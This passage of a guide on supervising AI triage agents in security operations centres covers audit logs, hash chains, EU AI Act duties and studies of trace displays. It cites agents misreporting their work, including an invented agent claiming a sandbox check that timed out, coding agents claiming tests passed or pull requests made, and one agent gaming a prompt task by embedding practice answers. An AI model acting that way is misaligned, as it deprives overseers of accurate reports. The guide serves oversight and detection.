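Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as use. Crowley's 79% covers any AI or machine-learning tool and comes from a survey for SANS, which sells security training. Google's figure of 5 million alerts is for an agent that Google sells, and it counts investigations rather than SOCs or satisfied customers.

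Nath and colleagues had public research funding and no product to sell. Of 373 Reddit posts that discussed adoption, 200 reported active use, 123 came from people considering or evaluating a tool and 50 from people doing neither. The share reporting active use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following year, though the earlier figure comes from only 26 posts. People who post about AI on Reddit are probably keener on new technology than most analysts. Among posts that described the tools' uses, scripting and queries (28%) and reports (26%) were more common than triage and incident response (18%). Even if most SOCs have adopted AI, most may not have an agent closing alerts.

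### Questions for a vendor

A buyer should ask to see a wrongly closed alert in a demonstration, preferably one from the buyer's own SOC, and put these questions while it is on the screen:

1. Where can an operator see that a check failed, timed out or never ran?
2. Does each step on the display come from the tool's own record or from the model's description of what it did?
3. Which alerts did the agent dismiss at the first step, and which did it never examine?
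4. What data can the agent not see, and does the console make that clear next to the verdict?
5. What does the audit log contain, is it on by default, and can we export it together with the full trace?
6. Which actions can a verdict trigger before a person has read it, and where do those actions appear?
7. In the test behind your accuracy figure, how many alerts were real attacks, how many of those did the agent close, and who decided the correct answers?
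8. When an analyst corrects the agent, can we see which later verdicts the correction affected, and can we reverse them?
9. Can every analyst who has to judge an alert open all the evidence that the agent used?

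## Recording what the AI did

A console can show a failed link check only if something recorded the failure. A SOC therefore must decide what to record before it switches an agent on, and should record enough for someone who was not on shift to reconstruct the run.

### The fields of a useful record

For each step, the record needs the model and its version, the instructions it ran under, its inputs, the tool call with its arguments and result, the agent's permissions, any human approval, the time, and a link to the step before. Here is a complete entry for the sandbox check in the invoice case, with invented details:

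```
run             R-2291, reported email, message 4471
step            3, requested by step 2 (model call)
time            2026-11-17, 09:14:31 to 09:15:01 UTC
agent           triage agent, version 3.2
model           example-model, snapshot of 2026-10-02
instructions    triage prompt, version 14 (stored copy P-14)
input           message 4471 in full (stored copy M-4471)
tool call       open_link
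arguments       target: link 1; time limit: 30 seconds
result          error: timed out, page not loaded
permissions     own account: read mail, open links, close alerts
approval        none for this step; standing rule 7,
                set by the SOC manager on 2 November
system record   sandbox job 88120
previous hash   5b1e...c07a
hash            e94d...2f13
```

Some of these fields can seem unnecessary until something goes wrong. A model name without a date can refer to a different model next month. In the university SOC, the agent mistook a request for an image for an attack. A version number on the prompt would let reviewers determine whether it already told the agent to inspect web traffic at that point.

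The permissions field shows whether a blank result could be due to missing access. The approval field matters most when nobody approved the step individually. In that case it records the standing rule that allowed the step, so a reviewer can identify the manager who switched on automatic closing.

The links show that the timeout was among the model's inputs when it closed the alert. They do not show what effect it had.

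### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Vendors name these fields differently, which is awkward for a SOC that runs agents from two of them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is writing conventions for generative AI that should help. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation with a link to the operation that started it. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model call's span consists of the operation and the model requested. Agent runs and tool calls have spans of their own, so the invoice case would look roughly like this:

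```
invoke_agent triage agent
    chat example-model
    execute_tool open_link           error: timed out
    chat example-model
    execute_tool domain_reputation   0 matches
    chat example-model
    execute_tool close_alert         closed, false positive
```

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including a new name for the field that holds the model's provider. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" there, with no official release.

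Software written for v1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format unless someone switches it over. Two agents in the same SOC can therefore store the provider under different field names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's runs. The conventions are still worth using, since the alternative is a private format that no other tool can read, but each entry should include the version it follows.

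A trace that follows the conventions can still be of little use to a reviewer. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allows software to capture prompts and responses but does not require it to, and software that captures them must let users turn capture off. A trace may contain neither the email nor the agent's answer. None of the changes Greptime lists adds a field for permissions or human approval, so a SOC will probably have to define those fields itself. The provider's name is also only the recording software's best guess, and it can be wrong if calls pass through an intermediary.

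### Three accounts of the same run

Records of an agent's work come from the systems it touched, from the software that runs it, and from the agent itself. In the invoice case, only the agent's account is wrong:

| Source | Its account of the link check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | Job 88120 timed out after 30 seconds, page not loaded | Which alert the job was for, and what the agent did next |
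| The software that runs the agent | `open_link` returned an error; the agent later closed the alert | Whether a change the agent requested took effect |
| The agent's self-report | "Link opened in sandbox, no malicious behaviour seen" | Whether any of this happened |

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that the environment an agent runs in should write the agent's activity journal automatically. The paper offers no data, but the principle is sound, because an agent that writes its own journal can make the same mistake there as in its verdict.

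The record kept by the software that runs the agent also has gaps. If the agent runs a script that changes forty mailboxes, the software may record only a single command. A tool can also report success for a change that never happened, as a later section discusses. The best evidence of a change is the record kept by the system the agent changed.

An agent's trace is worth comparing with the logs of the systems it acts on. Suppose the trace shows the agent deleting a phishing email from 12 mailboxes. If the mail system recorded only 11 deletions, one employee can still click the link. If it recorded 13, something used the agent's account outside the recorded run, which might be a fault or an intruder with the agent's credentials. This comparison works only if the agent has its own account, because if it shares one with an analyst, the mail system's log doesn't distinguish the agent's deletions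 from the analyst's.

Self-reports are still useful because they are the quickest way to find out what the agent concluded. A console should label them as the agent's account and show the tool results next to them. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is also a self-report, and is covered in its own section.

### What agents' closing summaries contain

The best evidence on how much a self-report leaves out comes from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compared the agent's final message in each session with the tool calls that the software logged as it ran. The study did not test the messages on readers, so it does not show whether they mislead anyone.

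On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. The researchers also gave a language model each message alone and asked it to list the types of action the message implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Compared with the log, its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20. F1 combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered, and a perfect match scores 1.

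Both figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, even if one of them is the true claim that the agent edited 30 files. A list of four correct actions would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13 against a log of 59, close to the median score of 0.14. Summaries are supposed to be short, and an operator reviewing the invoice alert could do without most of the trace as long as the summary mentioned the timeout.

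The claims the messages did make are more worrying. A manual check of 99 claims found a supporting action in the log for only 36. That share does not apply to agents' claims in general, because the sample came from the harder cases, which simple matching of file names and commands had failed to settle. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but running no tests. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to change shared code, when its log contained only commands that inspected an automated build and read some files. The invoice agent made a similar mistake when it reported the result of a check that had never finished.

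Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a second model check the first model's reports, and it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the check by hand had rejected. Its estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported is probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. The checker was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A current model may well do better, but a SOC should still test its checker against human judgements before relying on it.

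The study also reports that when an agent departs from its stated plan, its final message drifts back towards the plan. To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order:

- divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|, which is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order;
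- repair = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|, which is positive if the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Agents may well describe the plan they abandoned, but the correlation overstates the evidence for this.

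An incomplete summary was also only a weak sign that developers would later change or remove the agent's code. The final messages in sessions where they did so left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than those in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a display should mark any claimed outcome if the log contains no action that checked it. In the invoice case, the console would mark "no malicious behaviour seen" because no sandbox run had finished. The console would need a rule for each kind of claim, specifying which tool result would support it. A SOC could write these rules in advance for common alerts.

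### Making changes to the log detectable

An intruder in a SOC's systems has good reason to edit the logs, and so does an employee who approved the wrong action. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text changes the code. In a hash chain, each log entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash is calculated from its text and that stored hash together.

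Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy version works on the same principle. Each letter has a value, from a = 1 to z = 26. An entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of its letters plus seven times the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Text | Letter total | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
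|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open link | 96 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 96 = 96 | 096 |
| 2 | timed out | 107 | 096 | 7 × 96 + 107 = 779 | 779 |
| 3 | alert closed | 114 | 779 | 7 × 779 + 114 = 5,567 | 567 |

Now suppose that someone changes the second entry from "timed out" to "no threat", which has a letter total of 101:

1. Anyone who recalculates the second entry's hash gets 773, but the stored hash is 779, so the change is obvious.
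2. If the culprit also replaces the stored hash with 773, the third entry gives the change away, because it still has 779 as its previous hash.
3. If the culprit rewrites the third entry too, its hash becomes 525 and the whole chain is consistent again. Only someone who has kept the old final hash, 567, can now detect the change.

The SOC therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a separate system that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can alter. Without that copy, someone could also delete the last few entries, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. If the SOC makes a copy every minute, an intruder has at most a minute to rewrite new entries unnoticed.

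A changed text can easily have the same toy hash as the original, because rearranging the letters doesn't change the total. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that finding a second text with the same hash is not feasible in practice.

A chain proves that nobody has altered an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. If the agent falsely comments "Link opened in sandbox, no malicious behaviour seen" and the SOC adds that comment to the chain, the chain will preserve the false statement. It also cannot reveal an action that was never recorded, because the entries before and after the gap will still fit together. A buyer offered a "tamper-proof audit trail" should ask who or what writes the entries. If the agent writes them, the trail is protected from later changes but is still the agent's own account of what it did.

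### Retention, privacy and secrets

A full trace of the invoice case contains an employee's email and perhaps a customer's bank details. Traces can also contain secrets, such as passwords pasted into emails, password-reset links that can open an account by themselves, and access keys that a badly written tool may include in its arguments. Anyone who can read the traces can use these secrets, which makes the traces valuable to an intruder.

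The software should replace credentials with a marker before it writes an entry, so that a reviewer knows something is missing. Automatic filters are good at finding keys in a known format but will miss a password in an ordinary sentence, so the SOC also has to limit who can read traces. That makes it harder to let everyone who judges an alert see all the evidence. One compromise is to give analysts the full traces of alerts assigned to them or sampled for review, and to record who opens each trace.

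Deleting data from a log is harder if the log is a hash chain, because removing an email from an old entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the email separately and put only its hash in the entry. The SOC can then delete the email when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. Short, guessable items such as phone numbers need a random value added before hashing, and the SOC must delete that value along with the item. Otherwise someone could hash every possible phone number until one matched.

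How long a SOC needs to keep traces depends on how late mistakes are discovered. If a SOC discovers in May that an intruder got in through an email whose alert the agent closed in November, the trace will already have been deleted under a 90-day limit. Wrong closures take the longest to discover, so the SOC needs to keep traces of closed alerts at least as long as traces of escalated ones.

Most SOCs can afford to store full traces. If each trace takes half a megabyte, 1,000 alerts a day would produce about 91 gigabytes in six months. A million alerts a day would produce 91 terabytes, and a SOC with that many alerts might keep full traces only for those the agent investigated in depth and a random sample of the rest. Data protection law may also limit how long an organisation can keep personal data.

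### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

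Most SOC tools will probably not count as high-risk. The critical infrastructure entry covers "safety components", and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside it. On its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission gives the example of a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff, and does not consider it high-risk.

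The tool in that example only raises alerts and works independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that can cut machines off the network is harder to classify, especially if one of those machines controls a pump. Under the amended Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the guidance also names AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope under Annex I. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might fall under a different Annex III entry, on monitoring workers.

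The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and not law. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission expected to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A SOC that runs agents near industrial equipment should therefore get legal advice on its own case.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the basic logging duty for high-risk systems. They must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring their operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The appliedAI Institute points out that for other high-risk systems, the risk assessment and the system's purpose determine what to record. A SOC therefore could not simply copy a log schema from the Act.

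Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to keep these logs for at least six months if it controls them. Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, the same duty for logs under their control. Other EU or national law can set a different period. If the agent is cloud-based, a deployer may have to read its contract carefully to establish who controls which logs.

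The European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart is not enough to prove that oversight has been assigned this way. The evidence it recommends includes who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next. The approval field in the sandbox check's entry supplies some of this evidence by naming the rule and the manager who set it.

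Article 14 is the part of the EU AI Act most relevant to console design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must have suitable interface tools, and its overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

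Awareness is a modest aim. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning that the AI can make mistakes, but an operator could read that warning every day and still accept the closure of the invoice alert. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a SOC, the context includes queue length and the minutes allowed for each alert, which the deployer sets.

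## Displaying an agent's steps for review

A SOC that records its agent's steps also has to decide how much of the record to show operators and in what form. The common layouts are the full list of steps, a summary, a flowchart, an answer linked to its evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Researchers have tested these layouts mainly on web searches, programming and spreadsheets. People usually worked faster with the newer designs. Researchers have found much less evidence that people caught more of the agent's errors, and in two experiments people's confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

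### The invoice case in five layouts

In the invoice case, the agent tried a link, got a timeout, looked up the domain, found no record and closed the alert. The table shows how each layout might present that run if the designer relied on the agent's own comments for everything except the full list.

| Layout | What the operator sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of steps | Every entry, including "open link: timed out" | Nothing that the agent did, but the timeout is easy to miss in a long run |
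| Summary | "Checked the link and the domain, found nothing malicious, closed the alert" | The timeout and the empty lookup |
| Flowchart | Read email → check link → check domain → close alert | The result of each check |
| Linked evidence | "False positive: no malicious behaviour, clean reputation", with a link behind each claim | The timeout, until somebody clicks |
| Checklist | ✓ Link opened safely ✓ Domain reputation clean. Assumption: a domain nobody has reported is harmless | The timeout, and any requirement that is not on the list |

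Designers can fix some of these faults, for example by colouring the link box red in the flowchart. It is harder to show a check that the agent never made, such as whether the company has ever bought anything from this supplier. A checklist can show the omission, but only if it includes that check.

Summaries of security incidents have the same weakness as the coding agents' closing messages. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could reduce the analysts' effort and were easier to read.

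A person or a model has to choose which evidence to link to an answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs of web agents and judged that a person needed only 25% of them to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, dead ends and failed attempts, so it makes sense to leave most of a trace out of the first view.

But their definition of evidence excludes failed attempts, and they instruct their system to drop pages with connection errors. That is reasonable when a shopping agent hits a login page and finds the price elsewhere. In the invoice case, the same rule would remove the timeout, the one entry that should have changed the verdict. A SOC needs to count a failed check as evidence whenever the verdict depends on it.

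### Checking an agent's web searches

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on trace layouts, from three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. The system's agent uses a web browser while a person watches, corrects it or takes over. The display lists the planned steps and every action, with summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the pages.

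Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, first used the existing display. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

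In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened six times. Three of the users noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the user believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart held two.

These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent. They show that errors can go uncorrected even when users have a full trace, screenshots and the ability to step in, but because everyone used the same display, they don't show how much of the failure was due to the display. Some users noticed a problem and carried on anyway. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and remarking that this defeated the point.

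Participants also found the display long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Eight of the twelve wanted to do something else while the agent ran and review its work later. An operator would usually also review an agent's work on an alert after the agent had closed it.

### Flowchart, citations and checklist

The researchers then drew three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. The full trace remained available beside all three.

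Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged finished answers. With each layout they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Times participants turned to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

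The percentages in the top row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the case for checklists is weaker than it looks. Each layout also had its own tasks, and the errors in the checklist tasks may have been easier to spot. There were only two wrong answers per layout, so one mistake that everybody spotted would have produced a score of about 50% by itself. People also spent longer with the checklist and went back to the full trace more often, which may account for some of the difference.

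When explaining why they accepted wrong answers, half of the participants said at some point that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were satisfied because the screen showed evidence for each point they could think of.

Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a flowchart of the invoice case. The agent opened the link in a sandbox and then looked up the domain, just as a good tier 1 analyst would. The fault is in the results of those steps, not in the choice of steps or their order.

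One participant liked the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, and said the other two layouts suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". Another objected that citations only let readers check the steps the agent had taken: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

On average, participants liked the checklist best and the original Magentic-UI display least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original came first because of its detail. People seem to know that the errors are in the detail but still not want to read it.

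### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the final study, the researchers kept the full trace and added a checklist of requirements. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step and a highlighted screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement.

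Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, each judged four finished answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order of the displays across participants, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between the three layouts.

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. It is possible to work out where the two extra correct judgements came from, because the paper reports average confidence separately for each kind of judgement:

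| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display did not help people catch any more errors. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display. In a SOC, that would mean slightly less rework and the same number of missed attacks.

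People caught errors about 40 seconds faster. That would be valuable across hundreds of reviews, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect just includes zero.

The change in confidence is the most worrying result. With the old display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a SOC could send closures approved with low confidence to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right.

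This is false confidence as defined here, but the evidence is weak, with only 11 wrongly accepted answers for each display. The interval for the increase runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

### Reasonable steps and green ticks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest two reasons why people felt surer. The first is that the process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and so felt that the results were correct. The second is that participants tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the twelve checked things like the arithmetic, and they often missed an error in another part of the task.

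The other reason is the green ticks, which the researchers set by hand from the agent's own account. A requirement therefore got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers suggest that these highly visible wrong ticks might have raised people's confidence. One participant said that with the tick the system seemed "100% confident".

This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Nobody saw the new display without ticks, and the highlights, the links or the tidier layout could have been just as reassuring.

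The *HANSEL* experiment gives some reason to think the effect can occur without ticks. HANSEL shows the web pages behind an answer, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red. Fourteen people recruited through a university each reviewed eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer for each. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. Both displays also offered the list of steps.

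With HANSEL, participants submitted the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 75% with the ordinary display, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 with the ordinary display. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL, down from 168, and average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

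Zhang and colleagues report the extra confidence for all answers together, not separately for the wrong ones, so some of it may have been justified. But they also noticed that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. These participants were also accepting a process because it looked reasonable, even though the display showed only evidence.

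A higher confidence score is a poor reason to choose a display. *DiLLS* (2026), which presents the behaviour of several cooperating agents in layers of summary, raised users' average confidence in the failures they identified from 3.42 to 4.50, but this is an improvement only if those failures were the real ones.

If a SOC set the marks from tool results, the checklist for the invoice case would look like this:

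```
Requirements
  ?  Link opened in sandbox        timed out, page not loaded
  ?  Domain has a clean record     no record found
  -  Supplier known to company     not checked
Assumptions
     A domain that nobody has reported is harmless
```

The list here has no ticks, which accurately reflects how little the agent established. If the SOC writes the list, the operator judges the agent by a standard the agent did not choose.

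Comparing an agent's claims with the actual state of the system can also correct those claims. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), such a check reduced the number of wrong final claims from a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model but made no difference for a GPT model. The tests had no human reviewers. It is still unknown whether operators catch more errors when the ticks on a checklist come from tool results. A study could test this fairly easily by giving people the same checklist with no ticks, with ticks from the agent's account and with ticks from the tools.

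### How far the results apply to a SOC

All three Magentic-UI studies were small (a later section covers how many people such a test needs), and all the participants worked for a large technology firm. They checked museum prices and recipes, not attacks. The researchers also made the checklists and highlights by hand. A product would need a model to generate them, and the model would make mistakes. HANSEL's model, for instance, found 86% of the pages that people had marked as evidence, and it occasionally presented its own reasoning as text from the page.

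Analysts might do better than these participants because they know more about phishing than the participants probably knew about topics such as aquarium tickets, but there are stronger reasons to expect them to do worse. The participants had an open browser and a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and many redid the task themselves. Half the answers they saw were wrong, whereas an operator may have to review hundreds of correct closures before reaching a wrong one. The recipe site in the study, unlike a phishing email, was also not designed to fool them.

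Showing reviewers the live page as evidence is also a bad idea for phishing, because the page may be dangerous to open and the attacker may have removed or changed it since the agent's visit. A screenshot that the sandbox took during the visit is safer to open and is better evidence.

### Finding a step and noticing a fault

Two other experiments appear to contradict the poor result for the flowchart. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with errors in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces, half of them shown as diagrams and half as the coding tool's ordinary log. They got 95% right with the diagram and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

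In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with eight people. AgentGUI displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, and clicking on one opens its activity feed, timeline, files and terminal. Participants using it answered questions about finished runs in 90 seconds on average and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One score of 50% with the existing dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

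These improvements are large, but the task was different from the operator's. A reader who is asked "which step failed?" learns from the question that a step failed, and Zhao and colleagues even included guidance on where in the interface to look. An operator reviewing the invoice alert gets no such question and has to think to ask whether the sandbox ever opened the page.

In one run in the AgentGUI study, an agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It cheated by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the real test. An overseer ought to notice this, but a quiz on where things are in the trace does not measure whether anyone would notice it unprompted.

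A clear diagram of the agent's steps probably helps people who already suspect something is wrong. In a SOC, it is a good tool for a tier 2 analyst working out why an agent closed an alert that turned out to be an attack. It is less useful to an operator who has a minute to accept or reject the closure.

Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. Yet in one of the paper's examples, a user who had found three errors in a run clicked on the last step and read the agent's summary of what had caused them, without going through the steps in between. Even when people have a good diagram, they may use the agent's account if it is quicker.

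### Involving people during the run

Some designers argue that people should take part while the agent works instead of reviewing a finished run. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, using PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel.

PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it affects and a reason for the change. The user can then ask a question, correct that step, or start a new branch from it while keeping the original. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students and the rest financial analysts, each did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary.

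| | PISTA | Changes all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of an instruction | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. The paper reports no significance test for the first two, which matter most for oversight. Each task had five parts, and the difference in completion was about a seventh of one part. The count of problems includes some that the tool flagged, so it does not measure only what people noticed.

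Participants gave PISTA much higher ratings for control and for understanding what the agent had done. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful and successful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with a planted fault). PISTA clearly improved perceived oversight. The better explanations suggest people also understood more, but the evidence for effective oversight is weak.

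Sabouri and colleagues claim that users caught errors that a review afterwards would have missed. Their evidence is what participants said in interviews, and the experiment could not have tested the claim. The comparison version showed people a summary without the steps, so nobody reviewed the same formulas and explanations after the run had finished. Users may have caught the errors because they took part in the run or because they could see the formulas.

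They also argue that trust built step by step is better founded. For that to be true, people would have to trust PISTA more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which the study did not measure. One participant who trusted it more said that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The participant meant this as praise, but an operator who feels the same way after approving thirty sensible steps may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

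AgentGUI's developers also claim that their interface helps people steer agents. A user can interrupt an agent with a message, edit its task or switch it to a stronger model, but no participant in the study did any of these things. The steering experiment tested an automated manager, a second model that splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has met each one, and sends the agent back to work if it has not.

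After one such audit, a small agent completed its task in 78% of runs, up from 44%. Agents of three other sizes improved by 6 to 16 percentage points. The scoring program checked whether the required files existed, not whether their contents were right, and the experiment did not compare the audit with simply telling the agent to carry on. So the user study supports the claim that people can find things faster in AgentGUI, but the evidence for steering covers only automated steering. A SOC could use a similar manager to find skipped checks before an operator sees the case.

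Taking part in every run would use up most of the time the agent saves a SOC. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Noticing an error while watching also depends partly on luck. In the aquarium task, only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment.

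PISTA's rule for pausing could still be useful. An agent investigating a phishing email could run its lookups without interruption and pause only before changing something, such as deleting messages or disabling an account. PISTA's way of showing changes would also help at that point. When one formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows the user the formula instead of 500 highlights. Similarly, an operator could see "delete every message from this sender: 212 messages in 40 mailboxes" and click to view the full list. An overly broad rule is easier to spot in that form than in 212 separate rows.

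Branching would suit the investigation itself. Several Magentic-UI users wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and continue from there, which VibeTrace and PISTA both allow. In the invoice case, an operator could return to the sandbox step, allow two minutes instead of 30 seconds, and let the agent continue with what the page contains. This works well for steps that only read data. If the agent has already disabled the payroll account, returning to an earlier step in the trace will not undo the disruption to payroll.

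## Explaining a single alert with feature charts, confidence scores and counterfactuals

A classifier scores an alert in a single calculation, so the operator has no steps to review. The console can explain the score instead. Suppose that someone fails to log in to an employee's account 40 times in ten minutes, at three in the morning, from a country where the employee has never logged in. The classifier gives the alert 80 out of 100, and the system flags anything above 50. There are four common ways to explain that score:

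| Explanation | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Feature chart | Failed logins +40, new country +25, time of day +5 |
| Confidence score | 80% likely to be an attack |
| Written rationale | "Many failed logins at night from a new country. Someone is probably guessing the password." |
| Counterfactual | "From the employee's usual country, the score would have been 38 and the system would have closed the alert." |

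None of these explanations shows whether the employee is on a business trip with a phone that keeps retrying an old password, or whether any of the login attempts succeeded. The operator has to check the travel calendar and the login records to find out.

### How SHAP and LIME work

Feature attribution divides the credit for a score among the details that the classifier used, which are called features. The usual method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who contributed different amounts. It first works out the average score when the classifier has only some of the alert's real details and the software fills in the rest with values from other logins. Three features have eight combinations:

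| Real details supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Failed logins | 30 |
| Country | 20 |
| Time | 10 |
| Failed logins and country | 70 |
| Failed logins and time | 40 |
| Country and time | 20 |
| All three | 80 |

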